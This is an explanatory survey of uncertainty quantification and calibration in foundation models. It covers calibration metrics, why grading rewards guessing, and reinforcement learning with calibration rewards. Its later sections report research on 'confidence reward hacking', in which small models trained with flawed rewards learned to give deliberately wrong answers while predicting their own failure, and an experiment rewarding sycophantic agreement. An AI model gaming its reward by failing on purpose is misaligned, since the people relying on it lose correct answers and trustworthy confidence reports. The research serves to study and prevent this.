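# Uncertainty quantification in the development and deployment of foundation models

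## What is uncertainty quantification, and why integrate it from the start?

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means giving a model's output with a number, a range or a set of alternatives that shows how far the output may be wrong. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is a familiar example. Foundation models are large neural networks that developers pretrain once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys four families: language models, models that turn images and text into text, image generators and video generators. Researchers also build foundation models for molecules, materials and climate. A wrong answer from a foundation model usually looks like a right one, so users need another signal of when to check. In drug discovery, for instance, a model can score far more compounds than a laboratory can test.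 *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes how uncertainty estimates help researchers decide whether to trust a hit from a virtual screen, which compounds to test first, and where new data would help most.

In the National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a committee of 11 specialists studied how the US Department of Energy (DOE) could use foundation models in research. The committee wants UQ in the pipeline "from the outset, rather than retrofitted postdeployment", because early inclusion allows recursive calibration, scenario-based testing and adaptive trust assessment as a model moves between domains or facilities.

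The committee leaves "recursive calibration" undefined. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 80% of the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence are correct. The natural reading of "recursive" is that developers measure and correct any mismatch after each stage of development, because each new round of training can undo the last correction. Scenario-based testing means running the model through constructed situations, including rare faults, to see whether its stated uncertainty grows where its errors do. The committee sketches a sequence of test-beds for this, from simulators to live inputs. Adaptive trust assessment means expanding or restricting what people let a model do as evidence comes in, with options that include demotion and repeated acceptance tests.

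The call to integrate uncertainty quantification (UQ) from the start comes with two formal conclusions and a recommendation about what computational scientists call VVUQ, which combines verification (checking that the mathematics is sound), validation (checking that the model matches the real system) and UQ. Conclusion 5-1 is that no VVUQ methods analogous to those for traditional computational modelling exist for foundation models or map directly onto them. Conclusion 5-2 is that VVUQ, interpretability and reproducibility are critical to trust in opaque systems, and that integrating VVUQ would make foundation models more reliable and fitter for their purpose. Recommendation 5-1 asks DOE to lead the development of VVUQ frameworks tailored to these models, with built-in support for physical consistency, structured UQ and reproducible benchmarks. The committee is in effect proposing a research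 programme, since it asks developers to integrate from the start methods that, by its own first conclusion, the field has yet to work out.

Engineers can trace an error in a traditional simulator to an input or an approximation because the simulator solves known equations. They can't do this with a pretrained network, which can be wrong even when its predicted range is narrow. The committee gives the example of a model trained on geophysical sensor networks that fails when operators move it to power-grid control, because its training data contained too few of the rare events that matter there.

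Still, the passage cites no experiment that compares early with late integration, and it does not compare their costs. It also leaves unclear what counts as integration. The committee's list of techniques includes changes to the network, such as a separate uncertainty output for each type of data, as well as conformal calibration, which is applied to a finished model and uses its past errors to set the width of its prediction ranges. A developer could decide on the first day to use only methods of the second kind. "From the outset" might therefore refer to when planning starts or to when uncertainty methods are built into the model, and the two would differ greatly in cost.

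### Where an estimate can enter a model's life

A method is built-in if it changes how developers train or structure the model before release, and post-hoc if it works on a finished model without changing its weights. The table shows what each stage of a model's life makes possible.

| Stage | What happens | Where an uncertainty estimate can enter | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The network learns to predict broad data | Train several networks from different starting points and compare them; use layers that output a distribution; save intermediate copies | Control of the whole training run |
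| Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning shape behaviour | Train the model to attach a confidence to its answer, and penalise confident errors | The weights, and questions with known answers |
| Adaptation | A developer or customer fits the model to one field | Train several small add-on modules and compare their outputs; fit a correction to local data | The weights for the modules; outputs and labelled local cases for the correction |
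| Deployment | The model runs on live inputs | Read the model's probabilities, or sample several answers and compare them; withhold the doubtful ones | Sometimes only the text of the answers |
| Update | New weights, data or prompts replace the old | Measure and refit every estimate again | Knowing that something has changed |

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts UQ methods for language models into full training, fine-tuning and post-hoc estimation. It rates the computation required as high for the first two groups and low or medium for post-hoc methods. One full-training example replaces the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, with a version that includes a statistical estimate of its own error. Adding this to a released model requires retraining it. With a post-hoc method, by contrast, a customer can sample ten answers to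 the same question through a web interface and count how many agree.

Who has access to the model matters as much as the stage at which uncertainty is quantified. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (Alaa and Yu, 2024) divides the life cycle into an upstream part, which the developer controls, and a downstream part, where a user such as a hospital writes prompts or fine-tunes the model. The hospital often has only limited access, through an interface, to a proprietary product that keeps changing, and it cannot see the weights or the pretraining data. The developer has made many reasonable choices about which data to keep and how to clean them. Other reasonable choices would have produced different outputs, and Alaa and Yu point out that standard confidence intervals omit this variation. Only the developer can measure it. This is a better argument for starting early than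 any in the National Academies passage, though it supports documentation and access as much as new training methods.

Some early decisions also keep later options open, such as saving checkpoints, the intermediate copies of a model that a training run produces. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) measured how much checkpoints disagreed in their predictions for the same input, and found that the predictions to withhold were those that kept changing between checkpoints. The method is post-hoc because it alters neither the architecture nor the training objective, but it works only if somebody saved the checkpoints. Rabanser tested it on classifiers, regression models and time-series forecasters. A foundation model's checkpoints would be far larger, but the step of saving them is the same.

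### What the uncertainty is about

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task, so a forecaster cannot predict how a fair coin will land, even with unlimited data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model reduces it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term predictive uncertainty for the two combined. The National Academies add structural uncertainty, which arises when the data a model receives in deployment differ from its pretraining data.

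There is a standard formula for the split. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write it as

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x,\theta]\big] + I[y;\theta \mid x].$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The distribution $p(\theta)$ represents the remaining uncertainty about those parameters, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy that would remain if the parameters were known. The second term, the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty and measures how much predictions differ across plausible parameter settings.

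Two coins show the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For a coin known to be fair, the prediction is 50% heads and the total entropy is one bit, all of it aleatoric. A coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails gives the same prediction and total entropy. But the outcome is certain for either candidate coin, so the aleatoric term is zero. The whole bit is therefore epistemic, and looking at the coin removes it.

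Published definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Position* using a case with the same structure as the second coin. Epistemic uncertainty in this case is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of plausible models left, because only two remain. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so the estimates were mostly measuring the same thing. Liang and colleagues note that the formula is harder to apply to large language models because it needs a distribution over the parameters, which are too many to handle and often inaccessible.

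The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what information the model receives. If two classes of object overlap in weight and a model sees only weight, its uncertainty about the overlapping objects is irreducible, hence aleatoric. If the model also receives their colour, and colour separates the classes, that uncertainty disappears. Such cases are common in language. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the question "What is the capital of this country?", which has no answer until the context names the country. Kirchhof and colleagues use the release date of the first Harry Potter film, which differs between countries, and cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries. A chatbot that can ask "in which country?" can remove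 uncertainty that looked irreducible with one more message. More training would not have helped, since only the user knew which country they meant.

So the labels are useful shorthand for whether someone intends to collect data, look something up, ask the user, or accept the risk. Kirchhof and colleagues advise anyone who uses the labels to state which definition they mean and what they want the estimate for.

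### What form the estimate takes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product

$$p(y_1 \mid x)\;\times\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\times\;\cdots\;\times\; p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

in which each factor is the probability of one of the answer's $T$ tokens, given the input and the tokens already produced. This comes almost free with the answer, if the provider exposes it. It is a probability of wording, however, and the user wants a probability of being right. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.36, even if every one of them is correct. "10 cents" and "$0.10" compete for probability although they are the same answer. Estimators therefore correct for length, group answers by meaning, or ask the model whether its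 own answer is true and read the probability of the token "True".

A model can also state its confidence in words, generating "90% confident" or "almost certain" as part of its text. Users need no special access to see these statements, but the stated 90% need not match the token probabilities or the share of correct answers. Liang and colleagues describe such statements as often overconfident, which is why several research groups have tried to correct this through training.

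Scientific models usually predict quantities, and there the useful form is a range: a melting point between 140 and 155 degrees, with 90% stated coverage. Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the true value,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i \in C(x_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is now the true value in case $i$, $C(x_i)$ is the predicted range, and the bracket counts 1 if the range holds the value and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for a set of candidate answers. A range from absolute zero to the surface of the sun would cover every melting point, so anyone who reports coverage should report width too.

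Spread and confidence can differ, so Liang and colleagues use separate terms for them. In one of their examples, a small language model's sampled answers to a mathematics question have a low spread of meanings because they agree on a wrong result. Testing whether an estimate tracks correctness requires measuring it against known answers.

### How to score an estimate

Take $n$ answers. Let $c_i$ be the confidence attached to answer $i$, and let $y_i$ now be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if

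$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every confidence level $p$ that it uses. The common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into $M$ groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\big|.$$

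If a model attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 of them are right, the answers form a single group, and the ECE is $|0.70 - 0.90| = 0.20$.

Now let a second model attach 70% to every answer and be right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated, and it gives no help at all in telling the 70 good answers from the 30 bad ones. What it lacks is discrimination, which evaluators measure with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

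$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models so far score 0.5.

The Brier score responds to both faults. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model assigns it confidence $c$, the expected score is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest at $c = q$, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. Log loss, the average of $-\ln c$ for right answers and $-\ln(1-c)$ for wrong ones, is also proper, and it penalizes confident errors more heavily.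 The penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.7 at 50% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches certainty. ECE is not proper, because a model can reach zero by assigning every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy.

Two further invented models make the differences plainer. All four in the table get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
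|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 to all | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 to 60 answers (54 right), 0.40 to 40 answers (16 right) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 to the 70 right answers, 0.95 to the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row has the worst calibration and Brier score of the four, but its ranking is perfect. With some labelled cases, an engineer could discover that 0.95 means "wrong", relabel the scores, and have an ideal estimator. Relabelling can't fix the model that outputs 0.70 every time, because its scores don't rank the cases at all. Rabanser notes that, in general, calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Developers can therefore correct a wrong scale after release, provided the labelled cases resemble the cases in use. If the scores contain no ranking information, developers have to get it from more samples, from the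 inside of the network, or from a different model.

ECE has the weakness that it depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. The 0.29 in the last row comes from treating 0.99 and 0.95 as separate groups. Grouping everything above 0.90 together gives 0.28 for the same answers, and in other examples the errors within a group can cancel almost entirely. Errors can also cancel across subjects, so calibration is always relative to a particular population of questions. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and is right on 90% of chemistry questions and 50% of legal ones, is calibrated on an even mixture of the two but not on either subject alone.

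Ou and colleagues treat ranking, calibration and coverage as separate goals and classify the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on ranking. In the table, the second and third models are equally well calibrated, yet the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.15 because the third model distinguishes some good answers from bad ones.

Abstention puts these properties to work. The system gives an answer only if $c_i \ge \tau$, for some threshold $\tau$, and otherwise withholds it or passes the case to a person. Two numbers describe the result, the share answered and the error rate among the answers given:

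$$s(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad r(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}.$$

Papers on abstention often call $s$ "coverage" too, which can be confused with the coverage of a predicted range. If a wrong answer incurs a loss $w$ and a referral to a person incurs a loss $a$, answering has the lower expected loss when $(1-c)\,w < a$, that is, when $c > 1 - a/w$. If the loss from an error is five times the loss from a referral, the threshold is 0.80. At this threshold, the third model in the table answers 60 questions with 6 errors and refers the other 40. The model that always states 0.70 confidence refers all 100. The model that always states 0.90 confidence answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong, although its stated confidence implied 10 errors.

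## What does training do to a language model's calibration, and can calibration be trained for?

Pretraining tends to leave a language model's probabilities close to calibrated. Later training often undoes this, because it usually rewards correct answers and ignores how confident the model was. Several research groups have therefore added calibration to the reward. Small models trained with such a reward state their confidence much more accurately on the kinds of questions in their training data, and somewhat more accurately on other kinds.

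### Why pretraining calibrates

During pretraining, a network adjusts its parameters to reduce its log loss on a large collection of text. If $p$ is the distribution the text comes from and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[-\ln \hat p(x)\big].$$

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities minimize its expected value. Suppose a certain word follows a certain phrase 30% of the time. A model that gives the word a 30% probability has an expected loss of 0.61 on whether the word appears, while one that gives it 50% has an expected loss of 0.69.

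No real model reaches the true distribution, so this alone doesn't explain why an imperfect model should be calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, fill the gap with a short calculation. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model assigns more than some fixed probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is

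$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\Big|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A).$$

If the model generates texts from $A$ 40% of the time, but only 35% of real text belongs to $A$, the slope is 0.05, and making $s$ a little smaller lowers the loss. Training can therefore keep improving the model until the two shares are equal. The argument assumes the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which is plausible for a large one. But equal shares show calibration at only one threshold, so a model could meet this condition and still have a sizeable ECE.

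### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

If a person's birthday does not appear in a model's training data, the best a calibrated model can do is spread its probability over the whole year, at about 0.3% per date. Those probabilities are accurate, but when the model generates an answer, it produces one date, which will almost certainly be wrong. The reader sees "30 September" without seeing its 0.3% probability.

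The training data give a clue to how often this will happen. An estimator due to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next item will be new at the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues use it to set a floor under the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should make errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. In full, with $N$ training examples, the floor holds with a probability of at least 99% and is

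$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; u - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $u$ is the share of examples whose question appears only once, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ is the size of the gap $\hat p(A) - p(A)$ above. For a billion examples and no calibration gap, the corrections take off about one percentage point, which leaves a floor of 19%.

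The floor applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. National capitals appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Some errors don't come from missing facts, and a better model can remove them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one.

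The formula allows a model to avoid errors if $\delta$ is large. For example, a model that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" can avoid errors entirely, but its $\delta$ is large because its text no longer follows the frequencies of the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound and concluded that post-training reduces invented facts but worsens calibration.

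That conclusion can mislead, because calibration in the theorem is a property of the text a model generates, while users mostly care whether the confidence attached to an answer matches how often such answers are right. An assistant could decline every question about an obscure birthday, state 99% confidence in its answers about famous ones, and be right 99% of the time. It would be calibrated in the sense users care about, though not in the theorem's. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that makes few errors and states its confidence accurately.

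### How grading favours guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing about rare facts, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores zero, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an abstention may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

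Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, so a scoring rule that favours guessing can shape a model even if it is never used in training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

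Their remedy is to write the penalty into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, because a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. This is the abstention rule from the previous section, with the losses stated in the question. Stating them matters because the right threshold depends on the use: an error about a lift's weight limit costs more than an error about an acronym.

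The *Nature* paper tries the idea on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared each model's plain answers with a simple safeguard. The model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut errors but also cut accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalty in the question, the safeguard scored higher for every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model was told never to abstain, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead.)

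The plain answers are direct evidence of overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time, even though the prompt stated the exact penalty for an error. However, SimpleQA consists of obscure questions, and the same models may be better calibrated on familiar material.

### What post-training does to confidence

In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's probabilities for options A to D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right. The match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later experiments on small open models examine the cause more closely.

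The most common way to train models to reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares each answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the model also gives a confidence score with its answer, the score doesn't affect the reward, so the training doesn't correct it.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy on held-out HotpotQA questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on those questions but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets.

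Calibration on HotpotQA improved because accuracy rose towards the model's confidence, which was already far too high. After training, the model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and its ECE and Brier score both equalled its error rate of 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so it did not offset the increase in confidence.

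The theory that pretraining calibrates a model concerns the probabilities the model assigns to text, so it does not rule out the starting ECE of 0.53. Damani and colleagues measured confidence that the model wrote as a percentage, and pretraining does little to teach a model which percentage fits its own answers. Evaluating the calibration of token probabilities therefore provides little evidence about the calibration of written confidence, and vice versa.

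*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tests whether rewarding agreement with the user harms calibration. Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, -1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 extra for language that sounded certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the ECE of the option probabilities went from 0.097 to 0.103. This difference is not statistically significant ($p = 0.38$), so the experiment does not show the collapse in the title. The test was also weak, because training lasted only 750 steps and the model had already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training began. Longer or stronger training could give a different result.

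There is good evidence that rewarding only correctness leaves small models overconfident when they state their confidence, but much less evidence about the effects of other kinds of post-training.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward and leave the rest of the method largely alone. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

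$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty for the confidence. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at full confidence earns -1, and any answer at zero confidence earns 0.

Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$, so the model scores best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. With calibrated confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance scores 0.16. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing a worse answer just because it can be more certain whether that answer is right or wrong.

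This is not true of every proper scoring rule. With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, an answer with calibrated confidence $p$ has an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.5$ this is about -0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, because the model correctly predicted that it would be wrong. The break-even point is $p \approx 0.65$, so when the model's chance of being right is lower than that, it earns more on average by answering wrongly on purpose.

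### When a reward pays for wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general which rewards avoid this problem, which they call confidence reward hacking. Let a right answer at confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. They require three things: more confidence should never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one, the true probability should be the best confidence to state, and a better chance of being right should never reduce the expected reward. A scheme meets all three exactly when

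$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0),$$

where the values at zero are limits as $c$ approaches it.

The equation comes from requiring that the expected reward $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$ have zero slope at $c = p$. The condition at zero comes from the expected reward for calibrated answers, $c f(c) + (1-c) g(c)$, whose slope simplifies to $f(c) - g(c)$. Answers that are more likely to be right therefore have a higher expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, it's enough to check this at zero confidence. RLCR just meets the condition, because both rewards are 0 there. Log loss fails it, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. Doubling the Brier penalty also fails, because a right answer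 at zero confidence would earn -1 and a wrong one 0.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the grading scheme of Kalai and colleagues. If an examiner draws the threshold $t$ at random and the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds $t$, the average score is a reward that meets the conditions. RLCR is a case of this. Weighting the thresholds by $2(1-t)$ gives

$$f(c) = \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2,$$

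which are exactly the RLCR rewards for right and wrong answers. Training with RLCR therefore amounts to preparing a model for an exam in which it does not know the penalty for errors in advance, and low thresholds are more common than high ones.

To see whether hacking happens in practice, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct with several rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Some questions in the modified version of HotpotQA are harder because they lack the paragraphs needed to answer them. DeepMath is a set of difficult math problems.

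| Reward | A deliberate error pays more if $p$ is below | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Original HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 65.7 |
| RLCR | never | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 65.0 |
| Correctness, with a doubled Brier penalty | 0.50 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 65.1 |
| Correctness, with log loss | 0.65 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 |
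| Brier penalty alone | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model learned to answer every question wrong and to predict that it would be wrong. The doubled penalty is more worrying in practice because its effect is selective. On modified HotpotQA, it cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the model's chance of being right was more often below the break-even point. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Neither of the two flawed combined rewards did much damage on the original HotpotQA, so a developer who tested only on that dataset could have missed the problem.

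The conditions remove the incentive to fail, but they don't guarantee that training goes well. A hybrid of the Brier and log penalties meets them, yet training with it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. A reward that violates the conditions can also be harmless at the right scale. Shrinking the log penalty to about a fifth of its size lowers the break-even probability from 0.65 to about 0.013, and experiments with the smaller penalty showed no sign of hacking.

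Rewards that meet the conditions still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The Brier penalty weights the two equally, while others penalize one more than the other. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence, and the trained models' errors mostly followed that ranking. A developer could therefore choose a reward that makes a model more cautious where a confident error would be harmful.

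### RLCR compared with an added classifier

A developer could also train a model for correctness alone and add a confidence estimator afterwards. Damani and colleagues' direct comparison of the two approaches is one of the more useful tests of whether building UQ into training works better than adding it later.

They trained every version on 20,000 examples from their own modified HotpotQA. Each example has eight paragraphs, and the two that hold the answer are both present in a third of the examples, one is missing in another third, and both are missing in the rest. A program marked an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Four estimators were attached to the model trained for correctness alone:

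- two classifiers, each a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that learned from the first model's answers to predict which were right, one with log loss and one with squared error;
- a linear probe, which reads a confidence from the network's internal state;
- the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

The six other datasets cover trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics, and the figures for them are averages.

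| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, others | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, others | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, others | Brier, HotpotQA | Brier, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| + classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
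| + classifier (squared error) | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| + linear probe | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| + answer probability | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. But the better classifier reached an ECE of 0.07 without changing the first model, and the two methods had nearly the same AUROC and Brier score. Much of the gain for both came from matching average confidence to accuracy. A model that gave 62% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.24, not far above RLCR's 0.21.

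The answer probability had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, at 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. It ranked answers well but was poorly scaled, which a correction fitted to labelled cases can fix. The comparison doesn't include such a correction, although it needs far less compute than a second 7-billion-parameter model. With the correction, the answer probability might well have matched RLCR on HotpotQA.

RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other datasets. Its ECE is only slightly better than the classifier's (0.21 against 0.24), but its AUROC is 0.68 against 0.58, and rescaling can't supply the ranking information the classifier lacks. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from reasoning about its uncertainty, from adjusting its confidence as its skill changes during training, and from using the same internal representations to answer and to judge the answer. When they tested the first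 idea by removing the written analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness alone lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

Even so, an ECE of 0.21 is too high for anyone who wants to use the stated confidence as a probability. RLCR's confidence in conflicting answers is also inconsistent on some datasets. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question, the confidence it gave to the different answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, as it should when only one can be right, but the total was often above 1 on other datasets.

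The results were closer after training on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but the classifiers ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. On other subjects, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25 and the better classifier had 0.27. A variant that first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects. But its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the pretrained model's 47.8%, perhaps because the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

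*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, tests RLCR on the newer Qwen3-8B. It reports that RLCR lowered ECE from 0.34 to 0.02 on medical diagnosis and from 0.48 to 0.13 on hard HotpotQA questions, compared with a reward for correctness alone. On programming tasks, ECE fell only from 0.56 to 0.53, and only 27% of the programs were correct. The method can therefore fail even on the type of task it was trained for, so developers would have to check each type separately.

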